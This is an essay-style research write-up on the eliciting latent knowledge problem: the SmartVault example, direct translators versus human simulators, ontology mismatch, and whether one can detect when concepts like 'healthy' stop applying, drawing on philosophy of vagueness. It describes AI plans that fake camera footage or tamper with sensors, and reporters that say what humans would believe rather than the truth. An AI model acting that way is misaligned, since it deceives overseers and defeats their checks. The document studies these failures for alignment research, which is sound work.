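# Judging whether human concepts still apply to a predicted future without a trusted translator of the AI's world model

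## Prediction models, human concepts and the lack of a trusted translator

A prediction model takes in observations and a plan of action, and forecasts what sensors will show if someone carries out the plan. People who use such a model to choose between plans usually want to know more than the sensor readings, such as whether a patient will be healthy or whether a diamond will still be in its vault. The model may hold that information in internal variables that match no human concept. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report the information it holds when people cannot check the answer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on aligning machine-learning systems with human interests, gave the problem its name and present form in December 2021.

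ARC narrowed the problem by asking only for answers to questions that have a clear answer. But a question that has a clear answer today may not have one in some futures. If tiny machines have gradually taken over the work of a patient's organs and nerves, people who understand the situation might still disagree about whether the patient is healthy. ARC plans to avoid such futures, but recognising one seems to require translating the model's variables into human concepts, which is what ELK was supposed to do.

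### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond and a vast number of sensors and actuators. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to combine the actuators against a skilled thief, so the owner leaves that to an AI. The AI's core is a *predictor*, a model trained to predict what the camera will show next from the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People watch the predicted videos and judge which outcomes look good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements. A planner searches over many action sequences for one whose predicted video scores well with the second model, and the SmartVault carries it out.

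Some plans are simple enough for people to follow step by step, but people can judge many others only by the video. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake or feeds the camera a false picture then scores as well as one that keeps the thief out. More cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues consider them a sensible precaution but don't rely on them, partly because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat them all, and partly because the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the owner's own security system.

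The predictor has access to more than the viewer does. It can correctly forecast that a tampered camera will still show a diamond after a theft only if its computation registers the tampering somewhere. Otherwise it would forecast an empty pedestal. In this sense, the model "knows" something that the video leaves out. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge and work with cases that nobody would dispute. In these cases, a fact has observable effects, some feature of the computation tracks the fact, and this improves the forecasts.

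### Two reporters that fit the same labels

The obvious remedy is to attach a *reporter* to the predictor. The reporter reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is "no", people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

Training the reporter requires labelled answers, which people can reliably provide only for *familiar cases*, the situations they understand well enough. In the SmartVault, these cases might come from a weak AI operating the vault, whose attempts at tampering people can easily spot. The hope is that a reporter that answers correctly in these cases will still answer truthfully when a stronger AI does things people can't understand.

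To find out how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor does inference in a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which variables depend on which. The predictor fixes the variables for the earlier footage and the actions, computes probabilities for all the others, and outputs a forecast of the later footage. A variable might stand for something as coarse as whether the diamond is in the room or as fine as the voltage on a wire. The human viewer also has a network, with different variables. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real neural networks are messier than this. But they want a strategy that works in the worst case, so they rule out any strategy that fails in even one plausible world, however unlikely that world is.

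The desired reporter is a *direct translator*, which computes each of the human's variables from the predictor's variables and answers from the result. Suppose the human has one variable for the diamond's location, with the possible values "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor has no such variable and instead stores what is at each position (x, y, z). The translation is then a short loop that goes through the positions until it finds the diamond, checks which of the human's options covers those coordinates, and sets the human's variable to that option. The loop does not use the video, so a false picture on the camera does not affect the answer.

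A *human simulator* extracts only the footage and the actions from the predictor. It works out what a person would conclude from them and gives that answer. After a well-hidden theft, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

Training cannot separate the direct translator from the human simulator. Let *s* be the predictor's internal state and *v(s)* the footage and actions that a person would see. Let *T(s)* be the direct translator's answer and *H(v(s))* the human simulator's. People label each training case by looking at *v(s)*, so the label is always *H(v(s))*. In familiar cases people are right, so *T(s)* = *H(v(s))*. Both reporters therefore match every label and incur the same loss. They differ only in cases where people would be wrong, and a carefully built training set contains none of those. Careless labelling makes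 things worse, because the human simulator can reproduce a labeller's mistake and score better than the direct translator, which is penalised for being right.

A penalty on complexity might favour a direct translator over a human simulator even if the labels do not, because the simulator has to contain the person's whole model of the world, whereas the translator needs only a definition of each concept in the predictor's terms. Christiano and colleagues argue that this advantage may disappear as the predictor grows. The human model has a fixed size, but the functions that link the predictor's variables to "diamond" may grow until simulating a person becomes the simpler option. They found penalties on computing time more promising, though also not sufficient.

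The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then offered prizes for better ideas and, according to its *ELK prize results*, received 197 proposals in early 2022 and awarded prizes to 32 of them. ARC sorted the main families of proposals by the counterexamples that defeat them. One family would reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state, because a human simulator has to give the same answers whenever the video is identical, whether the diamond is safe or has been stolen behind a hacked camera. This approach fails because a bad reporter can use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick arbitrarily among the stories consistent with the video.

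Another family of proposals relied on continuity. In a series of scenarios, a thief raises a screen in front of the camera a little faster each time, until the movement fits between two frames. At that point the human simulator's answer flips abruptly from "stolen" to "safe", though almost nothing in the world has changed. A penalty on abrupt flips would catch this if small changes in the predictor's state corresponded to small changes in the world, but they need not. For example, if the predictor stores its picture of the world as a list of sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes the list but can greatly change what it describes.

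### Ontology mismatch

*ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the 2021 work, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. An *ontology* is the set of basic variables and concepts in which a person or a model represents the world. An *ontology mismatch* exists when the person's ontology differs from the predictor's, so that the things people ask about are not among the predictor's variables. The grid of positions is a mild example, because anyone can see how to work out from the grid whether something is "inside the SmartVault".

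In harder cases, people might think in terms of rigid bodies and fluids while the predictor represents only atoms. Or the predictor might work at a higher level than people do, forecasting the course of a society from regularities in how ideas spread, with no variable for what any individual believes or wants. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, where the predictor's internal structure has no short explanation and is nothing a person would call an abstraction. How common such mismatches are is an open question. *Natural Latents* (2025), a theoretical paper on translation between world models, starts from the fact that two agents can make the same predictions about everything observable with quite different hidden variables, but it also says there is ample evidence that human and AI concepts tend to converge.

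A mismatch also undermines the idea of improving the labels. ARC considered having people adopt whatever world model predicts best and label cases with its help. In the worst case, that model has no variable for "diamond" or "robber", so people who adopted it could label only the footage and would still need to find how the model corresponds to ordinary things. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving from aliens the source code of the simulation we live in. If someone found the true correspondence between the code and everyday life, it might be obvious that it was correct. They do not want to rely on this, so they ask for a procedure that would recognise the right correspondence in any model. In a footnote they concede that they cannot specify precisely what the translation functions should do, or even why such functions should exist. Until someone can, nobody can certify that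 a given reporter is a direct translator, so people have no translator they can trust for a plan that depends on one.

The worst-case problem remains unsolved in late 2026. Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest model, even assuming no ontology mismatch. Experimental work such as *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still starts from the distinction between the direct translator and the human simulator. ARC now looks for mechanistic explanations of how neural networks produce their outputs. Christiano, who has returned to lead ARC, estimates in *returning to arc* (2026) that it has about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives.

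### Asking only questions with clear answers

Christiano and colleagues require a reporter to answer only *determinate* questions. These are questions that already mean something to people, in situations where the right answer would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what was happening. For example, a thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the original has plainly stolen it. It is much less clear whether someone who replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years has stolen it, and ARC does not count either answer as a failure. The reporter also does not have to explain events that people have no concepts for, and may attribute them to chance.

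This restriction is partly methodological, since researchers can agree that a strategy has failed only when the failure is unmistakable. But Christiano and colleagues also think it may exclude very little that matters. In their view, keeping people safe is much like keeping the diamond safe. If AI systems protect people and leave them room to become wiser, people can settle the hard questions about what they want later. They sketch a scheme in which a person looks at possible versions of themselves a day from now, asks whether each has eaten, is unhurt and really is as they appear, and chooses one to delegate to. That successor chooses the next in the same way, forming a long chain. Each choice depends on mundane facts, which are easy to establish when the future is going well. Once it is unclear whether people are alive or healthy, they write, "something has already gone wrong". People should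 not choose such a future, so they do not need the correct answer to those questions there.

This is a reasonable judgement about which futures to want. It probably excludes some good ones, such as futures in which medicine has changed the human body a great deal, but people could postpone those until they understood them better. It is incomplete as a step in a procedure, however, because the planner receives only the reporter's answer, with no sign of whether the question has become unclear. If a reporter is asked "is the patient healthy?" about a future in which "healthy" no longer clearly applies, it will still output something, quite possibly "yes", and the plan will pass. Because the planner searches through a great many plans for the ones that score best, it may end up selecting a plan that gets an undeserved "yes", even if such plans are rare. The argument for the restriction assumes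 that someone or something notices that the answer has become unclear and rejects the future for that reason.

It is not obvious who would notice that a question no longer has a clear answer. In the sample code that Christiano and colleagues give for training a reporter, a person looks at the footage before the action, the action, and the footage afterwards, then poses a question they think has an unambiguous answer. This is good enough for familiar cases, but in unfamiliar ones the person's confidence that the question is clear comes from the same video that hid the theft. A patient who smiles and walks about on camera looks like a clear case of a healthy patient, whatever has happened inside the body. The gap between the direct translator and the human simulator therefore appears again, as a gap between whether a question is determinate and whether it would look determinate to a person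 watching.

Christiano and colleagues gave a partial reply in 2021. Suppose someone asks an AI to make a strawberry on a plate from scratch. It is unclear which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, so they suggest asking why the thing on the plate looks like one. An ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from a seed, which came from an earlier plant, and so on back to a plant that was growing before the AI did anything strange. An object put together atom by atom has no such history. Asking about this history replaces a doubtful question with several better ones and would catch many bad futures. But the answers about plants and seeds also come from the reporter, and somebody still has to judge whether "it grew from a seed" has a clear meaning in the future that the predictor describes.

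A *determinacy judge* is a procedure that tries to detect when a human concept has stopped giving clear answers. The question is whether this can take less work than full translation. If every reliable judge has to contain a complete and trusted direct translator, the restriction doesn't help, because anyone with such a translator would already have solved ELK. There is some reason to expect a judge to be easier to build, since it does not have to say whether the patient is healthy. It can also reject many clear futures, as long as it lets no unclear ones through and leaves enough usable plans. A radiologist can often tell that a scan is too blurred to read without reaching a diagnosis. But the blur is visible on the scan, while a predicted video may show no sign that "healthy" has stopped applying.

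## What makes a question determinate in a predicted future

A judge that is supposed to reject futures in which "healthy" no longer applies needs a standard for when the concept has stopped applying. Christiano and colleagues' standard is whether a person who understood the events would find the answer clear, even if nobody actually understands them. The owner of the SmartVault may never learn that a thief took the diamond, but the question of whether the diamond is still in the vault is determinate because anyone who did learn of the theft would know the answer.

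The standard does not specify how much this person has to understand. For research purposes, Christiano and colleagues also require the question to concern something concrete and to have a straightforward meaning, both in the case at hand and in the relevant training cases. The situation must be a central example of the thing in question. If the answer is a quantity, the competing answers must differ by more than any ambiguity in the quantity's definition. These conditions do not give a machine a method for sorting futures.

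### Four reasons why an answer may be missing

People watching a predicted video may be unable to answer a question for several reasons, most of which do not make the question indeterminate.

Sometimes a question has an answer that the sensors don't reveal. If the diamond is gone but the camera shows a fake, better evidence would settle whether the diamond is still there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* calls this a relative borderline case, because the doubt is relative to a particular way of finding out. For example, detectives could not always tell which of two identical twins had committed a murder until they learned that identical twins have different fingerprints. In an absolute borderline case, no method of inquiry would help, because the question is incomplete. If someone cuts one head off a two-headed man, a closer look at the body will not show whether they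 have decapitated him.

People may also understand what happened without understanding how. If a thief removed the diamond with technology that no human could comprehend, "Is the diamond in the room?" would still be a clear question, because people know what it means for a diamond not to be in a room. Similarly, doctors used anaesthetics for generations without knowing how they worked, but could usually tell whether a patient was awake.

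A new situation is a warning sign, since people rarely develop criteria for decisions they have never had to make. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says to expect absolute borderline cases among unfamiliar ones. But plenty of familiar things are borderline too. Men who are 1.8 metres tall are common, and no amount of measuring will settle whether such a man is tall. Conversely, if the owner of the SmartVault launched it into orbit, that would be unprecedented, but whether the diamond was inside would still have a clear answer.

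Finally, the concept itself may give no answer, and the question is indeterminate only in that case. The patient whose organs are now machines may be an example. People could decide to call this patient healthy, but they would be extending the word rather than discovering something about the patient.

These conditions can look the same on a screen, but confusing them leads to different errors. A judge that rejects futures because they are new, or because nobody can follow the mechanism, will reject good plans. A judge that passes a future in which the concept does not determine an answer has failed at its only task. Mistaking a hidden answer for a missing one is also risky when grading a reporter. ARC does not count either answer as a failure in an ambiguous case, so a reporter that concealed a theft could go unpenalized because someone wrongly judged the question ambiguous. People make the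 same mistake about questions that don't involve AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of where a snake's tail begins, which seems to have no answer, but the tail begins where the rib cage ends.

### Kumar's two problems

The alignment researcher Ramana Kumar distinguished hidden answers from missing ones in the comments under the Alignment Research Center's announcement. Kumar described a person who must label actions as good or bad from what the sensors show before and after. One problem is that observations leave things out, so a bad state can look like a good one. The other is that some states are so strange that they don't settle the question, and people would need further judgement and deliberation to decide what the answer should be.

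Ajeya Cotra replied that ARC was setting aside the problem of strange states, but still wants to cover thefts whose method people can't understand, as long as they can understand the outcome. Mark Xu was less sure that Kumar had described two separate problems. ARC wants correct answers about diamonds however alien the world becomes, partly because the world may grow strange much faster than people can learn to understand it. Xu also cautioned that the phrase "knew what was really going on" need not imply a long process of study. It refers to something like the answer people would give if the sensors were working as intended.

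Xu's reading works well for the diamond but less well for the patient. Xu suggested treating the claim that every state settles whether a diamond is present as an empirical claim about diamonds. There is no obvious reason to expect every state to settle whether a patient is healthy. Even if perfect sensors showed the machines in the patient's body, people might not know what to call the result.

Paul Christiano objected to dividing states into those that people understand and those they do not. People never know the full state, and their forecasts are almost never as good as the predictor's, so it is unclear in what sense they understand even ordinary states. He preferred to call a *property* of the world ambiguous or unambiguous in a given state. If a world contains one normal room and one crazy room, questions about the normal room are easy even though questions about the crazy room, in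 the same state, are hard. Christiano admitted that real situations mix the normal and the strange far more thoroughly.

A determinacy judge has to consider a question together with a state. It need not reject a future merely for containing incomprehensible machinery, provided that the machinery does not interfere with the things people ask about. The judge also needs more than one verdict per future, because a clear answer about the diamond is little evidence that "healthy" still applies to its owner.

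Xu wrote that it could be unambiguous whether a state contains a diamond, yet ambiguous whether a human could detect it from any set of observations. Kumar thought these were the same ambiguity, at least if the observations include ones that people would have to act to obtain, for instance by first disabling nanobots that filter what they see. ARC conceded that it had no precise definition of "no ambiguity". But one can describe a toy universe in which the features that normally give rise to beliefs about diamonds are plainly present or absent, while no sequence of actions would let a person inside it find out which. This seems enough to show that a question can have an answer even if no one could ever discover it.

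### The chair, the neurons and the miasma

Several borderline cases in the 2021 work show that an event can make one question unclear while leaving a related one clear. In one of them, Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that describes the world as constantly changing fields, while people think of solid objects that persist. If someone asks whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago, the AI should say yes, even if it has no variable for a lasting chair, because people use "It is the same chair" to explain why the chair at 7:06 pm looks like the one at 7:05. That explanation would be false if somebody had secretly swapped the chair for a lookalike. If somebody had instead replaced it one tiny piece at a time during that minute, it would be less clear whether it is the same chair, but it would still be plainly wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing happened to it.

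The neuron example makes a similar point about people. Tiny machines have entered Bob's brain. Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says "7" because a machine altered the electrical field in a neuron. Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the explanation, since people have no better account of why anyone says 7, and facts about tiny machines are no worse in this respect than facts about the chemistry of neurons. Alice then asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". People can explain this answer by saying that Bob learned it and is inclined to be honest. If a machine has replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts and is working out the answer itself, it is unambiguously wrong to say that Bob answered "Paris" because of something he learned at school.

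The same machines therefore leave one explanation acceptable and make another false, depending on how much the human model specifies about the matter. Neither result settles whether Bob is healthy. As with the strawberry, Christiano and colleagues would rather ask how things came to look normal than whether the word "healthy" applies. That is often the better question, but if a plan depends on Bob's health, someone still has to notice that the word may no longer apply.

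In another example, people believe the flu comes from miasma, a kind of bad air, while the AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, and miasma is the only explanation people have for such clusters, the AI should say miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern people use the word for. If a bioterrorist poisoned everyone on the guest list, the AI should say it was not miasma, because the pattern arose in a different way. Christiano and colleagues admit the boundaries are fuzzier here. They would not accept miasma as a counterexample to a strategy, because the human theory is too poor to support unambiguous statements.

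Terms in current theories can have this problem too. *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* gives the example of the Ricci tensor, a quantity in general relativity. Because physicists know of specific faults in their best theory, the term is unlikely to refer to something in a straightforward way, but it is also unlikely to refer to nothing. The same could be true of terms in theories whose faults nobody has found yet. Our idea of health might fit a sufficiently advanced predictor's model of the world as poorly as miasma fits modern medicine.

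### Agreement among all admissible translations

"Miasma" might stand for any of several things in the virologist's world, and whether the word applies is clear when all of them yield the same answer. Philosophers have developed this idea for vague words. *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine 1975) treats vagueness as a deficiency of meaning and illustrates it with an invented word. A number is "nice" if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13. The rules do not cover 13, 14 and 15. They can be completed in different ways, and a completion is admissible if it keeps the cases the rules already settle. On Fine's account, a version of supervaluationism, a sentence is true if it is true on every admissible completion, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. So 20 is nice, 10 is not, and "14 is nice" is neither true nor false.

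The same construction works for predicted futures if one replaces completions with translations. Let *s* be an internal state of the predictor and *Q* a question. A translation *T* gives an answer *T(s)* to *Q* in each state. It is an *admissible translation* if it fits everything people mean so far by the concept that *Q* uses. Let *A(Q)* be the set of all admissible translations. Then:

*Q* is determinate in *s* if and only if *T(s)* = *T′(s)* for every *T* and *T′* in *A(Q)*.

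The idea of rival translations comes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who held that any language has many equally adequate translation manuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with John Locke's story of a prince and a cobbler who wake up with each other's memories. "The same person" might mean the same body or the same memories. Both rules fit past usage because nobody has met a case where they give different answers. According to *Vagueness and Second-Level Indeterminacy*, Quine accepted that a sentence could be true on one acceptable assignment of meanings and false on another, but did not allow that it might therefore lack a truth value. On Fine's account, such a sentence does lack a truth value.

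For example, "the patient is healthy" could have two candidate translations. One requires that the patient's body function normally. The other also requires that the patient's own tissues perform most of those functions. The table shows how each translation applies to five futures in which the patient looks well on video.

| Predicted future | Functions go on normally | Own tissues do most of the work | Determinate? |
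|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recovery | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Death behind a faked video | No | No | Yes |
| Cure by a drug that nobody can explain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recovery in the first hospital on Mars | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machines run the organs and nerves | Yes | No | No |

A hidden answer, an obscure mechanism and a new setting all leave the translations in agreement. They part only where the concept runs out.

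However, the result depends heavily on which translations count as admissible. If matching people's labels in familiar cases were enough, the human simulator would qualify. It would answer "yes" to the faked video while the others answered "no", and the question would wrongly count as indeterminate. The human simulator has to be excluded because people do not mean "looks healthy on video" when they say "healthy", and they withdraw the word when they learn of the fake. A translation that follows ordinary usage until some future date and then reverses every answer must also be excluded. It fits all past usage, but admitting it would make every question indeterminate from that date on. Christiano and colleagues set aside a similar reporter, which answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", and they expect realistic training methods to rule it out. A definition of admissibility would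 also have to rule it out, but nobody has a complete definition yet.

The definition is useful partly because it can give clear answers to combinations of unclear questions. Fine considers a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because no way of sharpening the words makes it both. Fine calls such links *penumbral connections*. A scheme can't capture them if it only adds "indefinite" as a third truth value and calculates the value of a combination from the values of its parts. If the blob is also borderline small, "the blob is pink and small" combines two indefinite sentences too, but it is indefinite instead of false.

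A plan for the SmartVault may therefore be acceptable even if some questions about it are indeterminate. After someone has replaced the diamond atom by atom, it may be unclear whether the stone on the pedestal is the original or a substitute. It is still clear that the stone is one or the other, and an owner who only wants a diamond may not need to know more.

Fine no longer holds the 1975 view. *The possibility of vagueness* (2015) proposes that vagueness is global, meaning that it belongs to a range of cases rather than to any one of them. If that is right, it may be a mistake to look for indeterminacy in a single state, as the definition above does. The definition can still serve as a practical test of whether today's meanings settle a verdict, and someone choosing between plans can use it without a final theory of vagueness.

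### Concepts that nobody fixed for the case

Unlike the gap in "nice", which anyone can see by reading its rules, the gap in "healthy" goes unnoticed until somebody thinks of the machines. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term *open texture* for this in 1945. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) explains that a predicate has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the predicate's established use nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether it applies. Waismann's example is a cat in the next room that one can look at, stroke and make purr. If it later grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead, nothing that people have said about cats so far would settle whether it was a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species.

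Waismann distinguished open texture from ordinary vagueness. People can make "tall" precise by agreeing on a height, but they can't remove open texture this way because they don't know what will raise the next doubt. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann does not satisfactorily separate points about meaning from points about knowledge, and the cat example shows how easily the two are confused. Whether the animal purrs is evidence about what is in the next room, but more evidence would not settle whether a purring giant is a cat, because that question is about the word.

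Questions often become indeterminate when an assumption that everyone took for granted stops being true. Shapiro and Roberts discuss the word "mother". People could once assume that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Once technology separated these roles, "which one is the real mother?" no longer had an answer. This suggests that a judge could look for broken assumptions, but nobody may have thought to write down the ones that matter most.

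Some words may be less prone to indeterminacy. Many philosophers think a term like "gold" refers to whatever natural kind the samples belong to, so science can settle cases no speaker ever considered. On this view, whether the object in the vault is made of diamond might have an answer even in some very strange futures. The view doesn't give the same help with whether it is the *same* diamond, or whether its owner is healthy. Shapiro and Roberts take no position on the underlying metaphysics, but they note that even natural-kind terms apply only in worlds sufficiently like ours.

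Open texture has two consequences for the definition. One is that nobody can write out *A(Q)* in advance. A question is indeterminate if two admissible translations disagree, and it may be indeterminate even if all the translations people have thought of agree, because they may have missed one that doesn't. Fine answers a related worry about vague language by arguing that speakers can grasp, as a whole, the admissible ways of making a word precise, much as one can understand what a precise shade of red is without being able to specify one. This is plausible for speakers, but it helps less with building a judge, which needs either translations it can compute or some indirect sign that the admissible translations would agree.

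The other consequence is that the definition has to go by what people mean today and ignore usage in the predicted future. When a new case arises, a community can decide it by convention, let the word take on two senses, or coin terms such as "gestational mother". The people in a predicted future may already have done this, and may all call the machine-run patient healthy. If the definition followed their usage, a plan could make any question clear by changing how people talk.

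### Borderline cases of "determinate"

The definition draws a sharp line between determinate and indeterminate questions, but the real boundary is almost certainly blurred. A patient with a pacemaker can be healthy, while a patient whose organs and nerves are all machines is a doubtful case. For some patients in between, it is unclear whether there is any doubt, which philosophers call *higher-order vagueness*. This makes the set *A(Q)* vague too, because it is unclear how much of the work a translation can require a patient's own tissues to do and still be a fair rendering of "healthy".

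Fine expresses the problem with an operator *D*, meaning "it is definitely the case that". A sentence is indefinite if neither it nor its negation is definitely true. But the claim that a sentence is indefinite may itself be indefinite. Fine sees no natural level at which to stop, although he notes that people's intuitions fail after two or three levels. As one remedy, he considers treating anything that even resembles a borderline case as a clear borderline case.

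This is a sensible policy for a determinacy judge. Let *A⁺(Q)* contain every translation that is even doubtfully admissible. It includes all of *A(Q)*, so if all its translations agree, those in *A(Q)* do too. A judge that requires agreement throughout the larger set will reject some clear cases but never pass an unclear one. This makes it a *one-sided test*, and its *coverage* is the share of clear cases it passes. It is difficult to include doubtful translations generously without losing all coverage. Adding a translation on which a healthy body contains no artificial parts would exclude everyone with a pacemaker, and adding the one that reverses its answers at some future date would exclude every patient from then on.

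The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Crispin Wright regards higher-order vagueness as an illusion and concludes that there are no definite borderline cases. Diana Raffman offers some empirical support for the view that nobody is ever obliged to call a case borderline, since a minority of fluent speakers will draw a sharp line between yellow and orange. If this is right, a judge trained on people's opinions about what is unclear will receive inconsistent labels. But the cautious policy only requires that people *may* treat a case as borderline, which Wright and Raffman do not seem to deny. A planner with many other options can use that permission often without losing much.

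### No single way of knowing all the facts

The other difficulty concerns the imagined person who understands what is happening. Charlie Steiner argued in the discussion of the Alignment Research Center's report that there is no such thing as the state of knowing all the facts. Someone can be given the facts in many ways, which can lead to different judgements in even mildly interesting cases. For example, two people could end up with the same information about the patient but learn it in a different order. One who spends a pleasant afternoon with the patient before hearing about the machines may conclude that the treatment went well. The other, who first sees scans of a body full of machinery, may conclude that the patient has gone and that something is imitating them.

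Steiner did not think that averaging over different explanations would solve this. Averaging may be reasonable when people converge on a few sensible answers. In other cases, people care about how they process the information and would consider a simple average biased. When people do not converge at all, Steiner would want the AI to notice and give their opinions little weight.

ARC replied that it only asks an AI to avoid unambiguously bad answers. If there is any way of revealing the facts after which a person would defensibly agree with the AI, the answer is probably not unambiguously bad, and ARC accepts it. ARC also pointed out that ELK never asks how good an outcome is, and that questions such as "did the diamond stay in the room?" leave less room for disagreement. This is true of ordinary thefts, where the owner would give the same answer whether they heard about the hacked camera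 or the missing diamond first.

The reply offers a reasonable rule for grading reporters, but that rule is too lenient for choosing plans. If one favourable way of telling the story is enough to excuse a "yes", a planner that searches for a "yes" will find futures that sound acceptable only when told that way. The same concern appears in the discussion under the report: optimisation may push an AI's plans towards the limits of human judgement. Another response was that ARC had postponed the problem without denying it, because ELK already fails in cases where the order of explanation hardly matters.

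A stricter rule would require the verdict to be the same under *every* fair way of explaining the facts, just as the definition requires agreement among every admissible translation. Steiner's cases would then count as indeterminate and the planner would avoid them, so the test would incorporate much of the objection. But the rule depends on what counts as "fair", just as the definition depends on what counts as "admissible". A sufficiently skilled speaker could talk some people into almost any verdict, so if every explanation counted, hardly any question would be determinate. Somebody has to decide which explanations are honest and which are manipulative. That depends partly on how people want others to inform and persuade them, which even a complete description of the patient would leave out.

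## The circularity argument, premise by premise

To reject futures in which "healthy" has stopped applying, people first have to recognise them. The obvious way is to work out what the predictor's variables imply about the patient's health, but that is the direct translator's job. The worry that this is circular rests on five premises:

1. Whether a question is determinate depends on what happens, not on how it looks.
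2. Only the predictor's variables represent what happens.
3. To tell whether those variables settle the question, one must know how they bear on it.
4. Knowing how they bear on it means having a translator for the question.
5. Nobody has a translator they can trust.

It seems to follow that, outside familiar cases, nobody can tell whether a question is determinate in a predicted future. People would then need to solve ELK before they could apply a restriction meant to make ELK easier.

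### Events, variables and trust

Premise 1 has exceptions, because some questions may have a clear answer whatever happens. Mark Xu suggested that, as an empirical fact, whether a diamond is present might be one of them. If so, a judge could pass every future for that question without looking at any of them. But few questions about people are likely to be so robust, and open texture makes it hard to show that any question is. Looks are usually good evidence about futures picked at random, since a patient who seems ordinary on video very rarely has machines for organs. But the planner picks futures for how they look, so it will tend to find the exceptions.

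Premise 2 is too strong, because people can also inspect the plan, and Christiano and colleagues accept that people will understand the simplest plans. If the plan is to lock a door, nobody needs the predictor's variables to know that the diamond will still be made of the same atoms. However, people need help with plans that are harder to understand.

A more troubling objection is that the predictor may not represent the decisive event either. It has to represent a hacked camera to forecast the footage correctly. But if machines replace a diamond's atoms with others of the same kind, the footage stays the same, so the predictor can forecast it perfectly without a variable for the replacement. Even a perfect reading of its variables would then fail to show that "same diamond" had become unclear. This is a gap in premise 2, but it doesn't help us escape the circle, because it makes a determinacy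 judge harder to build.

Premise 5 describes the state of research and could become false. One reason to hope that it will is *explanatory optimism*, the conjecture that general intelligences built from neural networks have few or no concepts that are both vital to their behaviour and impossible for humans to understand (*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that a language model could use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, partly because an idealised space of internal states has more possible properties than there are finite descriptions. This counting argument is weak evidence about any actual model, since a trained network uses only a tiny fraction of those properties. The paper leaves it to experiments to find out whether models use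 any that people cannot describe.

Even if the optimists are right that people could translate the AI's concepts, people still have to do the translation, and they need a reason to trust even a correct translator. Premise 5 therefore holds for now. But it doesn't help decide whether a judge could be easier to build than a translator, which depends on premises 3 and 4.

### Two ways of knowing how a variable bears on a question

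Suppose a contract requires delivery by noon but does not name a time zone. If the buyer and seller are in the same time zone, the question of whether the goods arrived on time has a clear answer. A lawyer who knows what could make the question ambiguous can establish that it has a clear answer without knowing when the goods arrived.

The phrase "how they bear on it" can refer to knowing what could unsettle the question or to knowing the answer in each state. Premise 3 is plausible on the first reading. Premise 4 is plausible only on the second, because that is the knowledge a translator provides. The argument needs the phrase to mean the same thing in both premises, but in cases like the contract, premise 4 is false on the first reading and premise 3 is false on the second.

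Someone might also reject premise 3 on the weaker reading. A judge could look for a sign that reliably appears when a concept breaks down, much as a smoke alarm detects a fire without identifying what is burning. The argument doesn't rule out such signs. People can test a smoke alarm by lighting a fire, but they would have to trust the sign in futures where they can't tell whether the concept has broken down.

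### Two stones and three bits

A small example, constructed here, shows how far judging and translating can come apart. The SmartVault's owner has a diamond, and somewhere there is a second stone that looks just like it. The predictor stores three bits:

- *u* is 1 if machines have exchanged the atoms of the two stones, one at a time, until each stone consists of the atoms that used to be in the other.
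- *v* is 1 if the stone on the pedestal is the one with an unbroken history going back to the owner's diamond, and 0 if it is the other stone.
- *w* is 1 if the vault is in orbit.

The owner asks, "Is this the same diamond?" Suppose exactly two translations are admissible. One is based on the stone's history and always gives *v*. The other is based on its matter and gives *v* if *u* = 0 and the opposite of *v* if *u* = 1. Each row of the table covers two states because the orbit makes no difference.

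| *u* | *v* | Same by history? | Same by matter? | Same diamond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Clearly yes |
| 0 | 0 | No | No | Clearly no |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | No | Unclear |
| 1 | 0 | No | Yes | Unclear |

The question is determinate in four of the eight states, those where *u* = 0, so a perfect determinacy judge can read *u* and ignore *v*. It contains no translator, and its verdict doesn't indicate the answer, because the answer is "yes" in two of the determinate states and "no" in the other two. If all eight states are equally likely, the judge's verdict carries 1 bit of information, while a full answer of "clearly yes", "clearly no" or "unclear" carries 1.5 bits.

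People could also have a translator that never makes an unambiguous mistake and still be unable to tell when the question no longer has an answer. A translator that goes by history reads only *v*. It is correct in every determinate state, but it also gives a plain "yes" or "no" in the four unclear ones. Translating and judging determinacy depend on different bits in this example, so the second is not a by-product of the first, contrary to premise 4.

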